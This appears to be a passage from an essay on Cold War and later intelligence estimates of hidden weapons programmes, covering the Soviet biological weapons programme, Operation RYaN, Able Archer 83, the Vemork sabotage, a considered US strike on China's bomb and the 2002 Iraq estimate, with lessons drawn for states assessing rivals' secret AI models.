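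Heavy use of the model is more likely to leave evidence. If a rival had spent a year using it to break into foreign networks, some of the victims would probably have found the intrusions. If it had made its owner's research several times faster, the company's later products should eventually have become better than its competitors'. An intelligence service that searches properly for these effects and finds none has some evidence against heavy use. Analysts who report that they "have found no evidence" could help their readers by also stating how likely they would have been to find it if the model had been used heavily.

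### Too many new missiles

Team B had little direct effect on the official numbers, according to Garthoff. Its conclusions quickly leaked to the press, and the military agencies dissented more boldly, but estimates of the most worrying Soviet missiles rose mainly because of new evidence. In late 1977 and early 1978 the Soviets tested two improved ICBMs, with better results than American analysts had expected. The analysts raised their estimates of Soviet accuracy too far and did not find the mistake until about 1983.

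Accuracy mattered because a missile has to land very close to an underground silo to destroy it. By 1978 analysts expected the American Minuteman ICBMs to become vulnerable to a surprise attack by 1980 or 1981, a supposed period of danger that became known as the "window of vulnerability". A few years later the agencies moved the date to the early 1990s. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) mentions projections of as many as 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. In 1990 the Soviet Union had about 10,700 long-range nuclear warheads, including those on submarines and bombers.

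In April 1989 the CIA reviewed its forecasts of Soviet intercontinental forces in a paper whose summary Garthoff also reprints. The total number of missiles and bombers had been easy to forecast since 1972, when the two countries agreed to limit it. Analysts found it much harder to predict how fast the Soviets would replace old weapons with new ones. In 1975 they expected the Soviets to replace more than 90% of the force by 1985, but the Soviets replaced less than 60%.

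Every estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how fast the Soviets would modernise their forces. The agencies usually gave several projections, from a low level of Soviet effort to a high one, and even the low projections were too fast. Of 17 weapon systems that analysts had expected since 1970, they predicted ten too early, six at about the right time and one too late. They once expected a new heavy bomber to arrive in 1978, but it arrived in 1988.

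The review gives several reasons why forecasts in the 1970s were too high. Analysts had misunderstood what the Soviet military wanted, some programmes had run into technical trouble, and the Soviets had slowed others to comply with arms control agreements. Analysts had also failed to foresee the rapid missile build-up of the late 1960s, then used it as a guide to how fast the Soviets would deploy later missiles, but the Soviets never came near that pace again.

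The bomber and missile scares had also come right after underestimates. The low forecasts of the 1960s followed the embarrassment of the missile gap, though it is hard to show that the embarrassment caused them. Uncertainty seems to have allowed large errors in either direction, and the most recent surprise may often have determined the direction.

Garthoff describes a steadier upward pressure on the estimates. Analysts sometimes included the planner's caution in the estimate itself, and they rarely considered that American preparations might lead the Soviets to build more.

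The 1989 review also shows how easily an agency can miss its own bias. Each year's analysts compared their forecast mainly with the previous year's, so they made small corrections to a large error. The review recommended comparing the latest forecast with all those from the past ten years. Forecasts of total Soviet warheads in the mid-1970s were about right, but only because two errors cancelled out. Analysts overestimated how quickly the Soviets would modernise, but expected about half as many warheads on each submarine missile as the Soviets deployed.

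### Counting across many estimates

A few researchers have tried to look at more than one episode. Latham, in *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting*, compared top secret American reports on the Soviet nuclear arsenal with counts that became available after the Cold War. He measured how hawkish each president was, partly by comparing the words of the president's defence speeches with those of the most liberal and most conservative members of Congress. He used only speeches from before each president received secret briefings, so the reports could not have shaped the speeches.

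The more hawkish the president, the higher the reports ran, and the effect was stronger for long-range forecasts. Latham attributes this to intelligence chiefs protecting their careers by telling presidents what they already believe. If so, a dovish president would tend to get low estimates. But the Cold War had only nine American presidents, and voters may choose hawks when everyone, including the analysts, is more afraid. Latham tried to allow for this but accepts that he could not rule it out completely.

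The political scientist Alexander Montgomery studied American estimates of foreign nuclear weapons programmes and later developed the work with Adam Mount. Koch's *Weapons grade* describes an early version from 2010. It covered 16 countries thought to have sought nuclear weapons, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s, and compared what American intelligence believed with what each country had achieved. The United States overestimated nine of them. Montgomery blamed existing policy for many of the errors, because estimates tended to become more alarming as relations got worse.

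Nine out of 16 is a modest majority. It would be weak evidence of a tendency to overestimate if the other seven were all underestimates, since a fair coin gives at least nine heads in 16 tosses about 40% of the time. It would be stronger evidence if most of the seven were accurate. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on the same subject, calls the American record uneven, with some programmes overestimated and others underestimated.

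The score can also change after the study is finished. One of Montgomery's examples of exaggeration was the American warnings in 2002 about a secret North Korean programme to enrich uranium, which he doubted. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American experts a modern enrichment plant. This makes the warnings a much poorer example of exaggeration, though it doesn't prove that they were accurate when analysts wrote them.

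David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, studied far more cases. They took 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and compared the probability analysts gave each event with whether it happened. The analysts were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Their main fault was too little confidence. Events they considered likely happened more often than they had estimated, and events they considered unlikely happened less often.

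This is good evidence against the idea that intelligence forecasting is hopeless, but weak evidence about whether analysts inflate threats. Predicting whether an event will happen differs from estimating the size of a hidden force, and an analyst can be underconfident without tending to overstate or understate threats. An agency could do well on all 1,514 of these forecasts and still overestimate every rival's missile force. To test for that, researchers would need many forecasts of the size of rival forces, with a record of which errors overstated the rival's strength.

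## What Soviet intelligence believed about hidden American programmes

Soviet intelligence officers were watching a richer country with better technology, and by the late 1970s some of them thought its lead was growing. That makes their position more like that of a state that suspects it is behind in AI than the position of American analysts, who were usually assessing a poorer and less advanced rival when they overrated Soviet bombers and missiles. Soviet officers suspected the United States of hiding a biological weapons programme, which it had in fact closed, and preparations for a nuclear attack, which it was not planning.

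### The programme Washington gave up

On 25 November 1969 the United States unexpectedly announced that it was giving up biological weapons. It destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities. Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere, which the Soviet Union opposed at first but accepted in 1971. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention of April 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons.

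*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), a summary for the US Congress, explains that American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection from the British draft of the Biological Weapons Convention. At the end of 1971, a few months before the convention was signed, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

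Three Soviet ministries and a new organisation called Biopreparat ran 40 to 50 laboratories and factories, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight factories stood in reserve for a major war and could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents along with the means to deliver them. The likely targets were Europe and China. The weapons could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence for reports of a germ warhead on a long-range missile.

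Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's second-in-command and left for the United States in 1992, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe the 1969 announcement and thought the Americans had hidden their work better. His account is good evidence of what people inside the programme told each other, but weaker evidence of what the leaders who approved the expansion believed, because he joined a few years later. He also has an obvious reason to remember thinking that the other side had banned weapons, since he spent his career working on them.

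American officials had helped to create the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons research. They continued after November 1969, telling Moscow through a double agent that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971. The messages ended by the middle of that year, about six months before the Central Committee made its decision.

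Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought this deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of their book, describes the effect more cautiously, as possibly reinforcing a belief Soviet officials already held. In 2014 Leitenberg told Congress that, judging from his interviews with former officials and scientists, the deception had not affected the decision to break the treaty.

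All of this could be true, since a government might decide to cheat for its own reasons and then make more anthrax because of a false report. The Central Committee papers that researchers obtained never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so they provide little evidence about a decision made in 1971.

The Soviet biological weapons programme began in 1928, when no other country had one, so Soviet leaders did not need an American programme to want their own. From 1949 they accused the United States of using biological weapons around the world, most famously in Korea, and Leitenberg says they fabricated every accusation. A Soviet official's claim that the Americans were cheating is therefore poor evidence that he believed it.

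Many people in the Soviet programme probably did believe that the Americans had a hidden one. They were following lines of research that the Americans had really pursued before 1969, some of which the US military had carelessly published, so they could easily imagine that the Americans had carried on. They also knew that their own government was breaking the treaty. But the belief seems to have served mostly to justify a programme that a small group of senior scientists, officers and arms officials wanted anyway.

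### Visits to empty buildings

In December 1991 a Soviet delegation went to the United States to check whether the American programme still existed. Alibek, who was a member, describes in his memoir visits to several former weapons sites, including Fort Detrick in Maryland and Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. He found buildings that the Americans had converted to other work or left to decay, and he concluded that the programme had ended. By his account, military members of the delegation still wanted to report officially that it existed.

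These officers had an interest in that answer, because an American programme was their best excuse for a Soviet one. But they also had an argument, since an empty factory at Pine Bluff shows only that nobody is making weapons there, and a government that wanted to hide such work would be unlikely to leave it at its best-known old sites. An officer who was 80% sure of a hidden programme, and who thought such a programme had a one-in-five chance of showing at the places he visited, should still have been about 76% sure after seeing no sign of it. The officers could also learn little from the laboratories still in use at Fort Detrick, because the treaty permits defensive research, and scientists working on vaccines handle some of the same germs as scientists working on weapons.

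Meanwhile, the Soviet government was denying a programme that did exist. The United States and Britain had learned a great deal about it in late 1989, when the director of one of its main laboratories defected. Between May 1990 and July 1991 their leaders and diplomats pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, knew about the programme but repeatedly denied it to President Bush and Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister. Soviet military officials also habitually lied to Gorbachev. A listener in 1991 could not have told the honest American denial from the false Soviet one by the words alone.

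AI laboratories create a similar problem, because the same model can repair software or attack it. Biopreparat was "an ostensibly civilian organization", in the words of CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, yet it managed a secret project to create germs that had never existed in nature. A Chinese official who knows this history may not be reassured that America's best models belong to private companies. He would also have no way to check a claim by Washington that it had no secret military model.

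The Soviets were wrong about whether the American programme existed at all, whereas American AI companies admit to having unreleased models, so a rival state mostly has to guess how good they are. The companies also have thousands of employees, who change jobs and talk. Still, the Soviet case suggests that a government should think hard before pretending to have a secret AI capability, because a rival might use the story to justify building a real one.

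### Operation RYaN

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, told a KGB conference that the new American administration was actively preparing for war and might launch a nuclear first strike. He made the search for signs of an attack the service's top priority. The search became known as Operation RYaN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack".

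Much of what is public about RYaN comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, and from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), which the US government declassified in 2015. (This was the panel that had pressed for Team B in 1976.)

According to the board, RYaN grew out of a computer model. In the 1970s the KGB told the Politburo, the small group that ran the country, that it could no longer assess the balance of power without such a model. The model went into use in 1979 and drew on 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data. It set American power at 100. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe with a score of 60, though they preferred 70. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

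The designers treated a score of 40 as the danger line. Below it, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. A partly censored passage in the report mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. But the board found no evidence that the Politburo had based any plans on the model, and did not know how much the leaders relied on it. The board suspected that a single number from a computer would appeal to them, because most had trained as engineers.

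Soviet officials also worried about having too little time to react. In late 1983 the United States was due to start deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Sources in the Soviet alliance put the missiles' range at 2,500 kilometres, enough to hit command posts around Moscow with little or no warning. The board put the real range at 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany.

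KGB officers abroad had to look for signs that an attack was coming. *The War Scare That Wasn't*, a 2020 article by Miles based largely on archives in former Soviet allies, describes these signs. Some were sensible, such as large troop movements or extra maintenance on nuclear missiles. Others included unusually full car parks at government offices, officials suddenly leaving dinners, blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock, and museums closing to move their treasures. The idea was that a government about to start a nuclear war would first try to save its leaders, its money and its history.

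A long list like this produces false alarms. The KGB and its allies eventually settled on 292 items. If each had only a 1% chance of turning up by accident in any fortnight, independently of the others, the chance of at least one turning up would be 1 − 0.99^292, or about 95%. An officer who looked hard enough would have something to report nearly every fortnight, even in perfect peace.

According to the CIA, Moscow cabled KGB stations on 17 February 1983 that RYaN had become especially urgent. The stations were to keep a permanent watch using all their operational staff, recruit new agents and redirect existing ones. Those in NATO countries also had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. Moscow believed that only seven to ten days would pass between a preliminary Western decision to attack and the attack itself.

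### How doubtful officers sent alarming reports

None of the London officers who did political reporting for RYaN believed that an attack was imminent. Two of them complained to the head of the station that Moscow was mistaken, and suspected that their own station was partly to blame because it had been sending alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters. Gordievsky later wrote that stations had to pass on alarming information even if they were sceptical of it.

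In March 1984 the London station sent Moscow a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise at the Greenham Common air base, in a top-priority cable "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after hearing a BBC report. The station also forwarded a story about a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on the list, and headquarters praised that report as especially interesting.

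The reports left out the context and seldom named sources, so readers in Moscow could not see how thin the evidence was or how little their own officers believed it. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called the result a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which worried leaders demanded more reports and the reports worried them further. Unlike the offices that each add 30% to an estimate to be careful, London's officers were mostly trying to keep headquarters happy. They often didn't send the fortnightly report until Moscow reminded them.

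But the board's best examples come from spring 1984, so they can't explain what Soviet leaders thought during the NATO exercise the previous November.

### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO rehearsed authorising and ordering the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. It was a command post exercise, in which headquarters practise sending messages and most troops do not take part. In the script, the Soviet Union had invaded several European countries and used chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes.

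NATO ran the exercise every year and Soviet intelligence always watched it, but parts of it were new in 1983. The script moved NATO forces through several stages of alert, and headquarters tried out new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. According to *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015), the US also flew 19,000 soldiers to Europe on 170 flights under radio silence during the same autumn series of exercises.

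The Soviet reaction was unusual. Soviet forces flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than in earlier years. They moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. From 4 to 10 November they suspended all other military flights, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.

American intelligence detected part of this at the time. Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, learned on 5 November that Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany were on heightened alert, some armed and ready to take off within 30 minutes. His commander asked whether to raise the readiness of American forces. Perroots said there was not enough evidence to justify it and advised watching carefully.

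In December Perroots saw an intelligence report that Soviet air units in Poland had also been on alert, including "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". State Department historians printed his 1989 memorandum about the episode in an *Editorial Note* released in 2021. If he had known all this in November, he wrote in it, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given." His restraint was partly luck, because fuller intelligence might have led him to recommend an American alert, which the Soviets could easily have taken for the start of an attack.

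### The dispute over the war scare

In May and August 1984 the American intelligence agencies told President Reagan that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. In May they judged Soviet talk of war to be propaganda, meant mainly to discredit American policies and stir up pressure abroad for peace. The 1990 board thought the fear was real and said the agencies had understated the danger. *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), by a CIA historian, reached a similar conclusion about the fear, but also found that the Kremlin had exploited the scare for domestic political purposes. Miles thinks leaders in Moscow were calm about Able Archer.

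| | Advisory Board, 1990 | Miles, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | US intelligence files, more than 75 interviews with American and British officials, Gordievsky's reports | Archives of Soviet allies, some Soviet party records, memoirs of and interviews with Soviet officials |
| RYaN | A major influence on how leaders saw the risk of attack | An unfinished research project that officials did not trust |
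| The air alert | Some forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO attack | A normal reply to a large exercise, and a signal of readiness |
| Soviet leaders | Genuinely worried, to a degree that is hard to gauge | Tense about relations with Washington, but not expecting an attack |

Miles has good evidence about the Soviet leadership. The Politburo held an emergency meeting the day after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, but at its first meeting after the Able Archer exercise it discussed only domestic matters. East German and Czechoslovak intelligence understood the script of the exercise well, and a spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Two months after his 1981 speech to the KGB, Andropov told the head of East German intelligence that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war".

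Miles also shows that the computer side of RYaN was far from finished. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence said the fundamental decisions about it had yet to be made. But the orders to the stations did not depend on a working computer, and officers were already sending reports.

Some of Miles's other arguments are weaker. He traces most accounts of a near-war to Gordievsky, who remembered an urgent telegram of 8 or 9 November that nobody has found in the archives. But the evidence for the air alert came from American eavesdroppers, and Perroots noted that Gordievsky knew nothing about it. Miles also says that the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise script turned to nuclear weapons, and that frightened commanders would have stayed ready. But the board thought the alert ended by 11 November, and the intelligence report that Perroots saw in December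 covered 2 to 11 November.

Later interviews with Soviet officers are useful but not decisive. Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior officer on the Soviet General Staff, said in 1991 that nobody had considered war imminent, but the board had a 1984 report in which he called it imminent. The KGB's own archives remain closed, and Soviet generals may not have told their allies everything.

The argument over the 1983 war scare continued after Perroots's memorandum was released. In *Apocalypse Averted*, Kaplan (2021) wrote that the new documents showed the two countries had come closer to nuclear war than historians had known. A month later, in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, Miles (2021) still called the scare a myth. The State Department's historians wrote that the Soviet military had "unquestionably" reacted differently than in previous years, but that the reason remained unclear.

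On this evidence, Soviet leaders probably did not expect an attack that November, though parts of their armed forces took precautions in case one came. The leaders worried more about the longer term. In January 1984 Jack Matlock, the White House's Soviet specialist, wrote that they were not overly nervous about an immediate clash but were very nervous about the next five to ten years and about "a decisive shift in the balance of military power". This is consistent with the KGB's work measuring how far the Soviet Union had fallen behind.

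Some officials may have exaggerated the fear for their own purposes. In their reply to Perroots, American analysts suggested that Andropov had played up the threat to win the military's support for his rise to the leadership. Reagan asked his ambassador whether the Soviets were really afraid or just making propaganda. The National Security Archive, which published many of the documents, thinks the Soviets were doing both, which is plausible.

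The board mainly criticised the agencies for giving Reagan one confident answer. It wanted them to set out each serious explanation, its rough probability and the danger of wrongly rejecting it. Even if analysts had seen only a one-in-ten chance that the fear was genuine, NATO could have taken easy precautions. Perroots, for example, suggested moving the exercise away from 7 November, a Soviet national holiday when the lack of normal flying made a real alert harder to spot.

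### What the fear led to

The Soviet Union never attacked the United States with biological or nuclear weapons, but it responded to its fears by building weapons, hiding them and preparing to use them. Before 1980, its missile submarines on duty had to be able to fire within four hours of an order. By the mid-1980s, they could fire within 20 minutes. This made the submarines harder to destroy in a surprise attack but left less time to discover that an alarm was false.

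RYaN lost its urgency during 1984, probably in part because the attack it was meant to detect never came. When the acting head of the KGB's London station tried to discuss RYaN with a senior friend at headquarters in January 1985, the friend replied with "a strong Russian expletive". Officers returning to London from Moscow in 1984 had the impression that headquarters was now more worried about an American technological breakthrough.

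## Attacks on suspected weapons programmes: Norway 1943, China 1964, Iraq 2003

Soviet leaders in the early 1980s feared an American lead but never attacked. Other governments have attacked, or seriously considered it, because of weapons programmes they could barely see. In 1943 the Allies sabotaged a factory in Norway because they feared a German atomic bomb. In 1963 and 1964 American officials discussed destroying China's nuclear plants, but the United States did not attack them. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, mainly on the stated ground that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which it turned out not to have.

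### Attacking on suspicion

Political scientists often explain preventive war by shifts in power. A state that is growing stronger cannot make a believable promise to behave well later, so its rival may prefer to fight now. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, objected that most large, rapid shifts come from decisions to arm rather than from economic growth, and that threats can deter states from arming.

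They argue that peace prevails if arming is perfectly visible. A state that started a bomb programme would invite an attack before it finished, so it doesn't start one. If arming is hard to detect, a state may be tempted to build the weapon in secret and reveal it only once it is finished. Its rivals know this, so finding nothing no longer reassures them. They may attack without conclusive evidence, and their target may never have been arming.

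In a simplified example with invented numbers, a government puts the chance that its rival has a secret programme at 40%. Its intelligence services have a 50% chance of finding a real programme and never raise a false alarm. If they search and find nothing, the government should lower its estimate to 0.4 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.4 × 0.5), or 25%, by the formula used earlier for the Soviet submarine detector.

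Suppose the government thinks there is a 0.25 chance that the programme exists. Stopping a real programme is worth 0.6 to the government, and it loses 0.1 from war whether or not the programme exists. The expected gain from attacking is 0.25 × 0.6, or 0.15, which is more than the loss, so the government attacks even though it thinks the programme probably doesn't exist.

| Chance of detecting a real programme | Belief after finding nothing | Expected gain from attacking | If war costs 0.1 | If war costs 0.5 |
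|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.15 | Attack pays | Attack does not pay |
| 90% | About 6% | About 0.04 | Attack does not pay | Attack does not pay |

With these numbers, the decision changes when the chance of detection reaches 70%. If the losses from war are set at 0.5, the government would have to be more than 83% sure, so in practice it would attack only if its intelligence services found evidence.

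The 40% was only an assumption. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, the rival considers the risk of attack when deciding whether to arm. Suppose a finished weapon is worth 0.6 to the rival, building it reduces the rival's payoff by 0.1, and being attacked reduces it by 0.3. With 90% detection, the expected return from building is 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1, or −0.31, so the rival does better not to build. With 50% detection, and a government that never attacks without evidence, the expected return is 0.3 − 0.15 − 0.1, or 0.05, which gives the rival a small incentive to build.

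Neither side can then settle on a fixed policy. The government would have no reason to attack a rival that never built, so building would become attractive again. But it would always attack a rival that always built, which would make building pointless. Neither side gains by changing its policy when the rival builds about 29% of the time and the government attacks after a third of its empty searches. At those rates, five out of six of these attacks hit a state with no programme.

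This gets worse when the government loses less by going to war. If its loss from war is only 0.05, it is willing to attack when it sees a one-in-twelve chance that its rival is arming, and eleven out of twelve attacks after an empty search are mistakes. Debs and Monteiro similarly conclude that more effective preventive wars are more likely to be fought against states that are not arming.

Uncertainty can also discourage war. Models of this kind usually assume that states know how much power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead has them estimate the shift from past and present capabilities and keep revising the estimate. Shifts in power still cause some wars in that model, but fewer than in the older ones. A government that doubts whether a programme will ever add much to its rival's power should value stopping it at less than 0.6.

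The simplified version also assumes that an attack works and that the only alternative is to do nothing, neither of which was true of China or Iraq.

### Heavy water in Norway

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Many of the physicists who later worked on the American bomb had fled Hitler, so they knew how good their former colleagues were but had very little news of them.

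One of the few visible clues was heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. It can slow the neutrons in a reactor, and a reactor can make plutonium for a bomb. The only plant producing heavy water in quantity was at Vemork, in southern Norway. Germany had occupied the country in 1940, and Norwegian informants reported that the Germans wanted much more heavy water than before.

The first attempt to destroy the plant, in November 1942, failed when two gliders carrying British engineers crashed. The Germans executed the survivors, and about 40 men died in all. On the night of 27 February 1943, Norwegian commandos trained in Britain got into the basement, blew up the equipment that concentrated the heavy water and escaped without firing a shot. The Germans had the plant running again within months. American bombers attacked it that November and killed more than 20 Norwegian civilians.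 When the Germans tried to ship the remaining heavy water to Germany in February 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing 18 people.

In June 1942, eight months before the commando raid, Germany decided against an all-out effort to build a bomb. The Allies didn't know this until the Alsos mission, an American team, followed the advancing armies to look for German nuclear research. Its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read a leading German physicist's papers in Strasbourg in November 1944 and concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. The following April, the team found the most advanced German reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction, in a cave under a church in Haigerloch.

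Even so, it is hard to call the 1943 raid a mistake. The Allies were already fighting Germany, so they risked a few men but not a new war. If the harm from the attack is set at 0.01 on the scale used above, any suspicion stronger than about 2% justified it, and nobody in London could honestly have put the chance that low. The German scientists also did want the heavy water for their experiments, although those experiments were a long way from producing a weapon. Vemork shows how readily a state already at war will attack a suspected programme, but it is weak evidence that such suspicion starts wars.

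The later attacks are harder to defend. By early 1944 British intelligence had largely concluded that Germany had no big bomb project, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, still wanted proof. The proof made little difference to his project. Goudsmit later recalled telling an army officer it was wonderful that the United States would not have to use its bomb. The officer replied that if the United States had such a weapon, it would use it.

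### The Chinese bomb

American officials were certain that China was trying to build a nuclear weapon, but unsure how, where, and how soon it would succeed. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified papers to reconstruct how close the United States came to attacking the programme.

President Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be the "most significant and worst event of the 1960s", according to one adviser. William Foster, who headed the government's arms control agency, remembered Kennedy wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese plants, since there were only a couple of them. The documents show that this went beyond talk, although McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later said it had not been serious planning.

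In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a long list of ways to coerce China, including sabotage by forces from Taiwan, a blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional air strikes and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. In their covering memo, the chiefs called overt force "unrealistic", partly because of the risk of escalation, but thought it might work with Soviet help. Kennedy's envoy raised the subject in Moscow that July, but Khrushchev wasn't interested and said nuclear weapons would make China more restrained.

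Kennedy's advisers then turned to Taiwan. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its ruler, proposed sending commandos. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to the plant at Baotou without being shot down. After the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba, he wanted no more operations based on hope. The CIA went on studying sabotage anyway, and in December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing. It required so many flights that the Chiefs also suggested studying a nuclear attack.

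All these plans rested on poor information. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium. When a U-2 photographed a heavily guarded site at Baotou in March 1963, they took it for a plutonium reactor, apparently because it resembled a French one. It actually processed uranium. Arms control officials believed that the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou had room for about 1,800 of the 4,000 compressor stages it would need to make bomb material, but it produced its first satisfactory bomb-grade uranium in January 1964. Sabotaging only Baotou would have left the most important plant intact.

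The case for attacking China's nuclear programme weakened when Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not alter the balance of power in Asia for the foreseeable future. Because the United States could strike China with nuclear weapons and China could not strike back, he thought Chinese leaders were very unlikely to use theirs unless China itself was under serious attack. According to the National Security Archive, a major State Department study of October 1963 recognised that the bomb would be useful to China for deterring such an attack. Robert Komer, on the White House staff, immediately saw that there was less reason to bomb China if it was going to stay cautious.

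Johnson's second study, in April 1964, looked at the attack itself. He saw benefits, since India and possibly Japan would have less reason to build their own bombs. But the Americans might not have found all the targets, and even a successful attack would delay China's programme by only four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

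In the model's terms, the Americans were practically certain that the programme existed, but attacking was still not worthwhile. If stopping it for good were worth 0.6 but delaying it by a few years only 0.2, a war that achieved only the delay would do more harm than good if its losses exceeded 0.2.

On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided that it was better to let China test a nuclear weapon than to take "unprovoked unilateral" military action. They kept the option of attacking the plants if fighting broke out for other reasons, and approached the Soviets once more without success. Robert Johnson's analysis probably helped, but it isn't clear that the president read more than a short summary. He also had an election in seven weeks and did not want a war with China over Vietnam.

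China tested its bomb on 16 October. The day before, the CIA's scientific intelligence chief had written that a test could come at any time but predicted it within "six to eight months". American scientists learned that the bomb had used uranium only when they examined the radioactive debris.

Burr and Richelson think an attack would have done far more harm than good, and China's later caution supports their view. Restraint may still have contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons. George Rathjens, an arms control official, complained at the time that Robert Johnson had given too little weight to that risk, and India tested a nuclear device in 1974.

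Some American officials still favoured attacking Chinese weapons after the United States decided against a strike in 1964. In the spring of 1965 American naval intelligence predicted that China would be able to launch nuclear missiles from submarines within a few years, and Navy officials proposed sinking the first such submarine on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s.

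### What Iraq hid before 1991

American analysts underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War and later overestimated it. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a coordinated programme. After the war they learned that Iraq had been working on several ways to enrich uranium and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected. President Bush appointed the WMD Commission to find out why the later estimates were wrong. Its *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) describes how the postwar discovery influenced analysts for the next decade.

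The analysts had learned that they were less likely to detect an Iraqi programme than they had thought. In the simplified model, a search that finds nothing leaves a 6% probability that a programme exists if the chance of detection is 90%, and a 25% probability if it is 50%. So it was reasonable for the analysts to be less reassured than before by finding no evidence.

For several years, American analysts handled their uncertainty about Iraq's nuclear programme well. In 1997 they thought Iraq would need five to seven years to produce the material for a bomb. They had no firm evidence that Iraq had started, and said they could not tell whether it had. International inspectors left in 1998, which gave Iraq more opportunity to cheat, but at the end of 2000 the analysts still saw no major steps toward a bomb.

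In March 2001 US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a high-strength aluminium alloy. The CIA decided that the tubes were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy, who knew most about centrifuges, thought the tubes were poorly suited to that use and more likely meant for artillery rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as rocket tubes that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. But the Army's experts on conventional weapons said the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident that they were for centrifuges.

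When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, CIA analysts called it a likely cover story. They attributed the general shortage of evidence partly to Iraq's skill at hiding things. The commission wrote that analysts had built a theory that almost nothing could disprove. Their reasoning went well beyond the lesson of 1991. Like Team B with the Soviet submarine detector, the analysts treated a lack of evidence as a sign of successful hiding.

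### The estimate of October 2002

In September 2002, when the United States was already debating military action, members of the Senate's intelligence committee requested what became the most famous estimate of Iraq's weapons, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, part of a Senate inquiry. The White House had not asked for it. The intelligence agencies had never produced a National Intelligence Estimate devoted to Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and they completed this one within weeks.

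*Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) states flatly in its opening judgements that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and that it would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. In the same judgements, the agencies admit that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes.

| Subject | Majority view in 2002 | Dissent | What investigators concluded later |
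|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme | Iraq was rebuilding it and would probably have a bomb by 2007–2009 | State Department: the evidence was inadequate | Iraq had not tried to rebuild it after 1991 |
| Aluminium tubes | For centrifuges | State and Energy Departments: probably for rockets | Best explained by rockets |
| Chemical weapons | Probably 100 to 500 tons in stock | None | No substantial stocks |
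| Biological weapons | Weapons in stock and mobile factories | None | No evidence of either |
| Drones | Probably for spreading biological agents | Air Force: mainly for reconnaissance | The majority was wrong |
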